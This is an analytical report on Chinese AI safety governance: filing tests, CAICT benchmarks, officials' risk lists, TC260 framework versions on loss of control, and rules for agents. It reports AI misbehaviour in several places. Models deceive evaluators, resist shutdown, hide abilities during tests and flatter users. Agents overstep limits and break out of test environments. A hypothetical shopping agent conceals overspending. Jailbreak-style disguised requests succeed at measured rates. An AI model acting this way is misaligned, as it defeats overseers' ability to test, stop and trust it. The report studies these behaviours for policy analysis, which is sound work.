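Fixed questions also fail to test how models respond to disguised requests. In July 2026 the Chinese company Dongbi Data (东壁科技数据) and Shanghai University of Finance and Economics published a test of 38 Chinese and foreign models on 313 high-risk science questions. 科学网's *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布* (2026) reports that direct requests succeeded 7.6% of the time, while the most effective disguise succeeded in more than half of attempts. Of the answers the models gave, 55.1% were both fairly reliable and easy to misuse. Under GB/T 45654, providers should make answers more accurate and reliable, which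 helps ordinary users but also makes dangerous answers more dangerous. The testers concluded that static tests cannot reflect the real risk for long and recommended continuous red-teaming, in which people look for ways around a model's safeguards.

An AI agent can also do damage without saying anything objectionable. Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, made this point at a press conference on 1 September 2026. 太原新闻网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that she described a shift from generating harmful content to acting autonomously (自主实施行动). A bank of questions and answers measures only harmful content. It also can't reveal when a model recognises the test and hides an ability, a problem TC260 now lists.

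### CAICT's voluntary tests

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has tested for some of what the filing standard leaves out. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and runs the tests with an industry alliance that helps bring companies in. In 2025 it examined 15 open-source coding models (nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek). The testers looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. They had the models turn written requests into code, rewrite existing code, and describe code in words.

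CAICT rated one model's risk as "controllable", three models' as low, nine as medium and two as high. According to Concordia AI, non-experts who asked for attack code in words got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of the more sophisticated attempts to get around their safeguards and resisted malicious rewriting tasks 53.7% of the time.

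These results are more relevant to catastrophic risk than anything in the 31 types, but they mix whether a model can write attack code with whether it will. A closed chatbot's refusals protect people as long as they hold, but for an open model the important measure is what it can do with its safeguards removed, which CAICT's published rates don't isolate.

CAICT has focused on content even when examining how a model reasons. According to ChinAI, a joint test by CAICT and Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 involved sensitive categories, which CAICT called a "new type of content security risk". Safety researchers elsewhere often read a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, but in this test CAICT treated it as another place where forbidden text might appear.

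CAICT scheduled its first tests of 2026 for June and July, with certificates and published results to follow. The programme covers models, development platforms, applications such as AI smartphones, security tools and infrastructure. One of the year's later tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when this contradicts the facts or the model's own principles. TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026) gives the results from November. The 26 models gave in to the user 9.4% of the time on average, and the worst did so 25.5% of the time. The average is not representative, because 14 models were above 10% and 11 were below 5%.

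In its January 2026 governance report, CAICT wrote that AI is harder to test and evaluate than traditional cybersecurity. It has also acknowledged that Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic law, policy and values, while foreign tests give more weight to frontier risks, meaning the dangers of the most advanced models. CAICT ranked loss of control fairly low among those risks.

Outsiders, including foreign governments and Chinese users, see little of this testing. CAICT has mostly kept the tested models anonymous, and companies rarely publish their own results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine had one at or before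 launch. The companies may have tested far more in private, and any model with a CAC filing should have been assessed, but the public can't see results that only the company and the regulator hold.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI governance in 中国网信, the CAC's magazine, on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0 of the Framework. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) notes that he tied AI governance to modernising the national security system under the new five-year plan. He set out six risks, which 格隆汇's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) lists in Chinese.

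Chen put political security first. He said hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-generated text and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours and stir up antagonism, which directly threatens China's political, institutional and ideological security (政治安全、制度安全、意识形态安全). He stressed the scale of the problem, citing more than 500 million users of AI products in China by June 2026.

The second risk was cyberattack. Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which AI finds vulnerabilities in bulk and AI systems fight each other. The third was espionage, including leaks by Chinese users who type sensitive information into foreign chatbots. The fourth was technological monopoly. Chen accused "relevant countries" of using export blacklists, technical standards and closed-source ecosystems to hold others back, which makes the complaint about closed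 models a national security matter.

Chen mentioned opacity only under the fifth risk, disruption of social governance. Chen wrote that the algorithmic "black box" and poisoned data may amplify existing prejudice, and that automated decisions make it hard to assign responsibility. The sixth risk was the changing nature of war, and none of the six was AI escaping human control.

English headlines blurred the source of the threat. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) names AI as the danger, but Chen's first risk is hostile people using AI against the Party's rule. Here he wants to protect the state's control over information and politics, which even a perfectly obedient model would still threaten if it obeyed the wrong people.

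China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists Chen's proposed remedies as closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a supervision platform that monitors risks and gives early warnings, and faster work on laws for AI research, development and use. Chen did not propose slowing AI development, and *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Beijing was dismissing American appeals to do so at the same time.

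An intelligence minister can be expected to write about spies and hostile forces, but Wang, whose agency runs the filing system, had given a different list twelve days earlier. She began with technical weakness, including opaque reasoning, then turned to leaps in capability, where she called for high vigilance towards extreme loss of control (极端失控). Illegal and harmful information came fourth, under misuse, alongside lower barriers to risky work in biology and genetics. Her last item was "technological hegemony", under which she accused individual countries of concocting false test reports to smear other countries' models. Chinese officials can therefore treat even a sound foreign safety test as a hostile act.

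### Unsafe by whose standards?

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, sharply criticized this system in 2025. He was responding to Western analysts who saw Chinese and international views of AI safety converging, partly because 17 Chinese companies had pledged in December 2024 to conduct safety tests and red-teaming. Colville argued that the same words describe different practices. Ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the new standard, in which red-teaming means testing models with a question bank that puts core socialist values first. In his view, key parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

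He based this partly on a set of sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard and partly created by a key body involved in drafting it. The questions treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratization as undermining national unity. Academic research or public art can count as extremism. A model scores as safer on such questions by withholding or distorting information that people elsewhere consider ordinary.

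Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and instead described the government's work to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen named some programmes but steered the user towards official ones. When asked about Taiwan, Zhipu's model answered that there was no democratization process there. Colville considers this a catastrophic risk in its own right, because AI can help an authoritarian government shape what a whole population believes.

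Three models and a handful of questions illustrate the conclusion but are too few to establish it, and the sample set is not part of the standard. Colville also says that these are not the usual questions about suicide or radicalisation, but the 31 types include terrorism and harm to physical or mental health. Most of the 31 would be familiar to an EU compliance officer.

But his central claim holds up, because other readers of the documents have independently reached the same conclusion. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft of a related standard on training data, says in its introductory note that the drafters' definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. The filing standard applies the same idea to training data by barring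 companies from using a website or dataset if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy". Because censorship is part of the safety test, a foreign government that accepted a Chinese safety certificate would also be accepting a political judgement.

### Could the filing system carry tests for dangerous capabilities?

The main reply to Colville is that Chinese officials now worry about much more than content, and there is good evidence for this. Wang's list is one example, and Zhang and colleagues point to others. In February 2025, the National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Later that year, version 2.0 of the Framework warned of lost control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

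The standard grew out of a February 2024 technical document in which TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and mentioned AI that replicates itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons. The final version left all of these out of the 31 types of risk that companies have to test for.

Zhang and colleagues want to put them back, and propose that China require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to what it will do if a model becomes dangerous. Such a policy defines capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. It also sets out how the developer will test for these thresholds, which safeguards it will add at each one, and what it will do in an emergency. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025.

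The paper's main contribution is to fit this idea into a system that Chinese officials already use. Under the Emergency Response Law, officials deal with emergencies in four phases: they try to prevent them and prepare for them, monitor for signs of trouble and warn people, respond when one happens, and rebuild afterwards. TC260 adopted the same phases in its 2025 guidelines on generative AI incidents. A safety policy written before launch would belong to prevention, and regular capability tests would serve as monitoring. The later phases would need other measures, such as cutting off access to a model or its computing power.

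Under their proposal, a company applying to the CAC would add a frontier safety policy to its documents and run catastrophic-risk tests alongside the existing assessment. They suggest using the evaluations that Shanghai AI Laboratory has already developed. The CAC wouldn't need a new agency or kind of permit, and it already routinely sets numerical thresholds.

The current standard includes none of this, and Zhang and colleagues were still recommending it in 2026. They write that existing measures mainly target content and security harms, not catastrophic risk. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing and one of the standard's listed drafters, has said that Chinese rules on frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and mainly depend on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". The 2024 pledge and its 2025 update are voluntary. DeepSeek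 has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills, but it did not publish the results. The CAC may ask leading developers for more in private, but such requests would not establish a general duty for companies.

The filing system would also need more change than the proposal suggests. It applies to services that can influence public opinion, but that influence is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A small chatbot for film fans may need a filing, while a powerful hacking model that a company uses only in its own laboratory does not, because Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts technology that is not offered to the public in China. By the time a model launches publicly, employees may have been using it for months, and its weights could already have been stolen.

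The testing method would have to change too. Testing whether a model can attack a network requires long practical exercises with tools and computers, run by people trying to bring out that ability. For biology, it can require studies that compare what people achieve with and without the model. The CAC could make such tests a condition of filing fairly quickly, since companies already expect to submit evidence before launch. Finding enough qualified testers would be much harder. So would deciding what counts as a fail, since a 90% pass rate would be far too low for these abilities.

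## What do official Chinese texts say about AI escaping human control?

Chinese standards writers have warned every year since 2024 that AI might escape human control. TC260 described this as a future possibility in version 1.0 of the Framework. By September 2026 it was also describing models and agents that had already got around their limits in tests. Officials also use the word 失控 ("loss of control") for much smaller failures.

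### One warning in three versions

The original warning is a single sentence in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). In the official English, "there is a risk" of AI acquiring outside resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and trying to seize control from humans. It is the last risk listed, after discrimination and the disruption of traditional social order. China Media Project (2024) highlighted it in the week of release as one of a host of risks.

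The warning in version 1.0 is less dramatic and slightly more tentative in Chinese than in the official English. TC260 wrote 不排除 ("it cannot be ruled out"), which admits a possibility without estimating its likelihood. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, translates the phrase that way. It also has AI "competing with humans for control", where the official English has AI seizing control.

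In version 2.0 (2025), TC260 kept 不排除 and most of the sentence, but began it with a new event, a sudden "leap" (跃迁) in intelligence that exceeds expectations. Such a leap might not give testers the warning that a gradual rise in ability would. TC260 didn't explain what would cause one. The Chinese heading, unlike the English one, also puts "self-awareness" in quotation marks (“自我意识”觉醒), which suggests that the drafters were wary of the term.

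TC260 also adopted a governing principle that year titled 可信应用、防范失控 ("trustworthy application, preventing loss of control"), which called for strict prevention of loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development (威胁人类生存发展的失控风险). According to The Straits Times, an expert interpretation on the CAC's website referred to a scenario of AI "breaking loose". Sheehan and Singer quote another interpretation by Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations and counted this among the most important updates.

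Version 2.0 proposed fairly conventional remedies. An appendix on trustworthy AI called for a system of human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For "extreme situations" it suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control", in effect an emergency stop. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) described the whole revision as a move from a static list of risks to governance over a system's full life cycle.

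One remedy looks stronger in English than in Chinese. In its English text, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) says developers "will be required to conduct regular testing" for a potential loss of control. The Chinese text says only 开发者定期进行测试, "developers regularly carry out tests". The Chinese describes the duty more accurately, since the Framework is guidance.

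### What changed in 2026

The wording of the preface to version 3.0 no longer suggests a remote possibility. TC260 writes that AI "has already shown" (已显现出) a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn and optimise by themselves and improve recursively, with each generation of AI helping to build a better one. TC260 calls for attention and vigilance (关注和警惕) over whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control.

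TC260 states the acceleration as fact but treats loss of control as an open question. It gives no measurements of the acceleration in the preface and doesn't propose slowing it down.

Among the general aims of Version 3.0, TC260 also lists 积极研究应对人工智能灾难性风险的共识性准则, "actively studying consensus norms for responding to catastrophic AI risks". TC260 is calling for work on what the norms might be, and does not specify who would have to agree to them. In the same sentence, it makes promoting innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务).

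Version 3.0 adds risks to human survival and development (人类生存发展) to the list of harms that call for timely action. The equivalent list in version 1.0 covered national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals.

The principle on preventing loss of control has become more practical. The 2025 version began with technical protection, value alignment and cooperative governance. The 2026 version begins with "loss of control over agent behaviour" (智能体行为失控), which TC260 calls a prominent risk, then covers laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It no longer mentions value alignment or the threat to human survival. An official who reads only this principle would probably think first of a badly supervised software agent.

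TC260 now discusses loss of human control under all three classes of risk in the Framework. It lists models that deceive evaluators or resist shutdown as an inherent risk, and warns that such behaviour challenges both the validity of tests and a system's "interruptibility" (可中断性), meaning whether people can stop it partway through a task. It lists AI escaping human control altogether as a derivative risk, introduced with the words 甚至可能 ("may even").

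Under application risks, TC260 describes agents that are given a legitimate task but overstep the rules, form their own intention to attack computer networks (自发生成网络攻击意图), and carry out the attack. In serious cases, this could cause a large security incident without warning. TC260 adds in a boxed note that advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and broken through the limits of test environments.

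This warning is more useful than the one from 2024 because it doesn't depend on AI becoming self-aware or wanting power. An agent only has to pursue an ordinary goal too single-mindedly and have enough skill and access. The warning is also based on events that others can check. TC260 names no companies in its note on unexpected behaviour, but the problem isn't limited to American ones. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment of Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026, a month before version 3.0 of the framework came out.

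According to the contents page of the Chinese text, the appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up about nine pages and the section on derivative risks about two, which gives a rough idea of where the drafters put their effort.

### Knowledge of weapons

The Framework has covered weapons of mass destruction since its first version, though version 2.0 is often credited with adding them. In version 1.0, TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It classed this risk as misuse of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. It also told developers to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of their training data and to trace the end use of their systems.

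The 2025 revision explained that training data is broad enough to include basic theory about these weapons, and that a model can add to this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which it looks up documents while composing an answer. Extremists could then use the model to gain knowledge and capabilities that existing controls keep from them. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably absorb dual-use knowledge in training.

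Filtering the training data is an incomplete remedy because it does not affect documents that the model finds later. A developer would also have to control what the model can look up and which requests it answers.

TC260 called this risk 核生化导武器知识、能力失控, "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here, "loss of control" (失控) means that dangerous people could obtain this knowledge from an AI, even one that follows instructions perfectly. Counting uses of 失控 in Chinese documents would therefore exaggerate official concern about AI escaping human control, because the count would include passages about terrorists.

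### Xi Jinping on human control

Xi spoke about keeping AI controllable long before he used the word 失控 (loss of control) for it. At a Politburo study session in October 2018, he called for research on AI's potential risks and for ensuring that it is 安全、可靠、可控 (*anquan*, reliable and controllable). He repeated the three adjectives at another Politburo session in April 2025, where he also said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Version 3.0's principle on preventing loss of control includes almost the same measures.

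The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, asked research and development organisations to make AI more explainable and predictable and to ensure that it "always remains under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). TC260 used the phrase in version 2.0, Xi used it in Shanghai in July 2026, and TC260 used it again in version 3.0. The 2023 text gave developers the job of keeping control, partly by making AI easier to understand. The 2026 principle relies on law, monitoring and emergency response, and doesn't mention explainability.

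Xi's Shanghai speech was mostly about development and international cooperation, and only one sentence mentioned 失控 (loss of control). Reuters therefore overstates a little when it says the speech put human control "at centre" of his message. Xi asked for close attention to risks, but didn't say which systems worried him or how an escape might happen.

The phrase "human control" also doesn't specify which humans, so a ministry could cite Xi to justify monitoring dangerous models or supervising more tightly what chatbots tell the public. Sheehan and Singer describe the fear as AI escaping human control, "and therefore the party's". Both fears apply to a system that nobody can stop, but only the fear of losing party control applies to a system that obeys a dissident.

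### The May 2026 rules for agents

The most practical official text on the subject is the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (the main economic planning agency) and the industry ministry issued it on 8 May 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, this was the first time China had systematically treated AI agents as a subject of governance in their own right and as future digital infrastructure.

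The three agencies want developers to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent. For example, if a company's office agent starts sending draft contracts to an outside address, the developer's monitoring should detect the unusual traffic, and an employee should be able to redirect the agent. If that fails, the system should cut off the agent's access to email. Recovery is the hardest part because the company can't undo a leak once a competitor has read a contract, even though it can restore a deleted file from a backup.

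All four abilities would also help against a much more capable system, provided someone discovers the problem. They would help less against an agent that behaves well while being watched, which TC260 describes among the inherent risks of AI.

Users are to keep "the right to know and the ultimate decision-making authority", in the translation by the trade publication Forkast. This is easy to apply when an agent asks before it pays a bill, but harder when it takes several hundred small steps to arrange a business trip, since approving each one might be as much work as booking the trip. A developer would probably have the agent ask for approval only for payments and other steps that are hard to undo. The user could then veto those steps and see a log of the rest, but the user's control would depend heavily on how well the developer had guessed which steps were harmless.

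The agencies treat loss of control as one risk among several. The Straits Times reports that they list "operational loss of control" with data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. The CAC lists "loss of behavioral control" with privacy leaks and unauthorised operations in an official question-and-answer text quoted by Forkast, and blames agents' high autonomy and wide permissions. Neither phrase implies that an agent has escaped human control or that anyone's survival is at stake.

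Reports differ on how binding the document is. Forkast calls it a regulation that "mandates" the user's final say, whereas Reuters calls it guidelines. Reuters's description fits the title better, because in Chinese administrative practice "implementation opinions" (实施意见) set goals for government bodies and industry and usually carry no fines of their own. Forkast also finds a push for "indigenous controllability" throughout the document, including agents that work with domestic operating systems and models, so here too "controllable" partly means domestic.

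### What counts as losing control?

Li Qiang, a specialist in military law at China University of Political Science and Law, looked for a Chinese definition of 失控 ("loss of control") for the Tsinghua glossary, dated 28 December 2025, and found no established one for AI. He writes that in general Chinese usage 失控 is the opposite of 控制 ("control"), so a writer first defines control and then counts anything short of it as loss of control. His finding is slightly overstated, because he himself quotes a 2025 white paper on agents that defines "behavioural loss of control" as an agent leaving its preset course through mismatched objectives, failed resource management or drift, with unpredictable physical consequences.

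Li then proposes his own definition. AI is out of control if it does not run according to the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise its operation and intervene in it (有效监督和干预).

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term much more narrowly. It applies the term only to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI falls in between, describing people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The evaluator METR based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample safety policy for an imaginary developer, mainly on the code.

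Suppose a user tells a shopping agent not to spend more than 5,000 yuan without asking. The agent spends 6,000 without asking, but stops when the user tells it to. Li's definition counts this as a loss of control because the agent did not run as the user intended, while the International AI Safety Report's definition does not, because the user could still stop it.

| What the agent does | Tsinghua glossary | International AI Safety Report | EU Code of Practice |
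|---|---|---|---|
| Overspends, then stops when told | Yes | No | No |
| Does its task, but too fast for anyone to supervise | Yes | Only if nobody can regain control | Perhaps, if nobody can reliably direct it |
| Hides its overspending, though the stop button works | Yes | Probably not | Perhaps, for the same reason |
| Copies itself to computers its owner can't reach | Yes | Yes, if there is no clear way to remove the copies | Yes |

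Li's definition is too broad to be very useful for counting incidents. Any serious software bug makes a system miss its intended objective, so a chatbot that adds up a bill wrongly would count as out of control. But the definition does cover the hidden overspending, where the button works and the owner has no reason to press it. The International AI Safety Report's threshold suits a discussion of catastrophe but gives poor warning, because by the time a case clearly meets it, control may be impossible to regain.

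Using a scale would avoid this choice. Apollo Research reviewed definitions from AI and from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and distinguishes "deviation", "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control by how severe and lasting the problem is. Chinese officials use 失控 for problems at both ends of this scale. The shopping agent's behaviour and most of the behaviour in the May 2026 rules would be deviations, while the contest for control that TC260 has described since 2024 would be strict loss of control.

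Li takes from a Chinese work on command and control the idea that controlling something requires assessing it clearly and accurately, as well as being able to correct it. Nobody can yet assess a large neural network that way from the inside. Li doesn't draw this conclusion, but by that standard people have never fully controlled one, even when it behaves well.

Li also suggests applying to AI, by analogy, two tests from international law that courts have used to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. A state has "overall control" if it funds or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. It has "effective control" only if it directly ordered the particular acts. The woman in Hangzhou would have something like overall control of her agent, since she set its task and limits, but not effective control of the extra purchase, which she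 never told it to make.

The analogy works well for assigning responsibility, a constant theme in Chinese writing on opaque models, but less well for safety. A government can be legally responsible for a militia that it armed and directed but can no longer stop, and the owner of an AI system could end up in the same position.

### No probabilities, stopping points or penalties

TC260 warns that AI could escape human control but has never estimated how likely this is or when it might happen. It uses 不排除 ("cannot rule out") in the first two versions and 甚至可能 ("may even") in version 3.0. Many Western official documents also avoid precise figures, which would be hard to defend. But without even a rough ranking, such as the one Concordia AI found in a think-tank report, a company can't tell whether to spend its safety budget on escape or on false outputs.

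The Framework's principles and grading factors also don't set a capability level at which a developer should stop training a model. TC260 grades risk by what a system is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used, then matches the measures to the grade. The first and third factors describe a product already in use, so they are poorly suited to a model still in the laboratory. The circuit breakers in version 2.0 have a related limit, because stopping a running system is a different decision from abandoning a training run worth hundreds of millions of yuan.

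Some Chinese experts would regard a fixed line as a mistake. In an interview excerpted by China Daily, the law scholar Wen Yuheng argued that safety measures should follow the specific risks that emerge as the technology develops, rather than aim for a fixed balance point between safety and innovation. That makes sense for robots and shopping agents, where regulators can learn from small accidents. It is a weaker argument for a sudden leap in intelligence, where the first accident might be a major one.

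The Framework also sets no penalties. Wen pointed to a softer incentive, the trust of users. Other Chinese laws can still punish a company whose agent leaks data or breaks into a network, but they apply because of the harm. A laboratory that trained a dangerous model without harming anyone might break no rule. This could change. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation.

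Outside checks are also limited. The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea that Anthropic supports. Chinese standards let developers commission third-party assessments and allow for outside researchers to test open models. CCTV News reported that under version 3.0, companies carry the main responsibility and are to build safety requirements into every step from design to a product's withdrawal.

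These gaps fit the view in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Officials who expect to govern a technology write about monitoring, emergency plans and user rights, and have less reason to decide in advance when to give it up. But the preface to version 3.0 shows that the drafters are not entirely sure AI can be governed. If a Chinese laboratory found that its newest model was improving its successor faster than the staff could follow, TC260's advice in that preface would be to pay attention and be vigilant, and the laboratory's managers would have to decide whether to continue.

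## What do Chinese researchers say about catastrophic risk?

Some Chinese scientists wrote about uncontrollable AI years before TC260 did. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, published an article on a coming "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human brain. Other Chinese researchers think the danger of losing control of AI is remote, or worry more about American power. Since 2025 Chinese laboratories have also published tests of what models can do and how they behave, and these tests provide some evidence for judging these opinions.

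### Scientists who take loss of control seriously

Huang chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory. In 2015 he was fairly optimistic about the superbrain. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a critical essay on three leading researchers, he expected machines to run without rest, cooperate at any scale and improve themselves, and he hoped they would be less narrow-minded than people.

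By 2021, Huang was writing about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can). He and six co-authors traced them to three sources: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". They thus treated opacity as a cause of catastrophic risk, a link that TC260 leaves out of its entry on explainability. Their remedies are muddled, though. They recommend evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, but a paragraph later they say this would be extremely difficult without simulating a whole brain.

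Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. He has since said it is better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear. That approach depends on someone doing safety research, and BAAI itself has not produced much of it.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who helped found AI research in China in the 1970s, said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control only once machines rivalled human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He blames deep learning's lack of robustness, controllability and explainability. He also thinks intelligence and control conflict, because an intelligent machine needs some freedom and initiative. If he is right, engineers can approach the "controllable" AI described in official documents but never fully achieve it. One answer is that a machine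 can be free to choose its means without being free to resist being stopped. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, is best known for his "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety and capability should advance equally, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph. It is a good slogan but hard to apply, since nobody has a common unit for measuring the two. His accompanying roadmap includes reading a model's internal mechanisms, which is still a research goal. But Zhou has put more resources behind his views than Huang has, and his laboratory does much of China's best work on dangerous capabilities. AI Safety in China (2026), Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that he also chairs a new AI safety standards group, with vice-chairs from CAICT and a research institute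 of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, he called for anticipating frontier risks and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term, and that people had given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. In November 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. Its proposals include international emergency protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models, according to Concordia AI's summary. However, the official accounts of the conference's main sessions did not mention AI safety. Zeng's group has since built its own set of safety tests, described in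 *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Zhang Ya-Qin, who founded the university's Institute for AI Industry Research, are probably the most eminent Chinese researchers to warn of catastrophic AI risk. They co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. They argued that companies are racing to build systems that pursue goals on their own, and that nobody knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the intended goals. People might then irreversibly lose control of them. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

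Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo made most of their warnings in Chinese, on Chinese platforms and often at events with an entirely Chinese audience, so the warnings are unlikely to be meant for foreigners. Scholars can't openly contradict the Party, but they have a good deal of room to speak where the leadership has no settled view.

### Managing risk alongside development

Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua, is associated with "agile governance" (敏捷治理), the idea that regulators should start early with modest measures and revise them often, instead of waiting to write a complete statute, because technology changes faster than law. In 2019, a national expert committee that Xue chaired made agile governance one of its eight AI principles. Under that principle, the committee also called for continuing research into the risks of more advanced AI.

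Other policy figures put more weight on development. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, thinks bringing AI to everyone matters more than chasing the grand narrative of AGI. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, in *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), praises China's focus on "balanced growth instead of simply building more powerful AI". There is a sound argument for this emphasis, since delay also harms people, such as patients at a rural clinic that could have used a diagnostic tool a year earlier.

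The clearest domestic reply comes from Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who rejects "develop first, regulate later" because the risks of AI are systemic. He wants a comprehensive law covering AI systems from design to retirement. He would later add a "safety valve" that lets the State Council, China's cabinet, temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies under strict criteria. This would partly fill a gap in TC260's Framework, which has no stopping point. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs an AI law now.

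The two camps overlap more than you would guess from their slogans. Xue also co-wrote the *Science* paper, which said governments must be prepared to halt development in response to worrying capabilities. Agile governance could include a halt, as long as officials decide beforehand what would trigger it.

### American dominance, and the argument that China isn't there yet

Huang Rihan of the Central University for Nationalities and Yao Haolong, a master's student at Huaqiao University, see the threat as coming from another state. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Arcesati and Creemers, describes an article in which the pair called leadership in AI a tool for preserving American hegemony. They expected generative AI to produce a monopolistic world of "haves and have-nots", and feared that Western countries would use it for cognitive warfare against China. They proposed that China set up regional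 organisations to share models, training data and technology with other countries. Arcesati notes that such pessimism became more common after the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips.

The fear of exclusion has a real basis, and it now comes with a safety argument. Several people consulted for Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) claimed that American limits on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with less of it for testing and evaluation. That is plausible for large experiments, but most tests need far less computing power than training a leading model, so how much a laboratory devotes to them is partly its own choice.

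The prediction of monopoly now looks wrong. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report from June that treats Chinese AI as a threat, counts at least seven Chinese developers that have released formidable systems as open weights. More suppliers would ease Huang and Yao's worry about dependence, but would not help keep any one model under control. Not all Chinese scholars of international relations share their priorities. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, has written about terrorists using models stripped of their safeguards to reconstruct dangerous biological material.

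Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds a more relaxed view that is common in industry. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026) reports his argument that China uses AI to solve practical development problems, while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. On this view, the extreme dangers come from a project that China isn't pursuing.

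A related argument is that Chinese models are too weak to be catastrophic. PACEbench, a 2025 test from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other institutions, provides evidence for a similar claim. In the test, seven leading models attacked simulated networks. They managed some simple tasks, did much worse when a network had several machines, and never got past real defences such as a web application firewall. PACEbench concluded that AI was not yet a significant threat in real cyberattacks.

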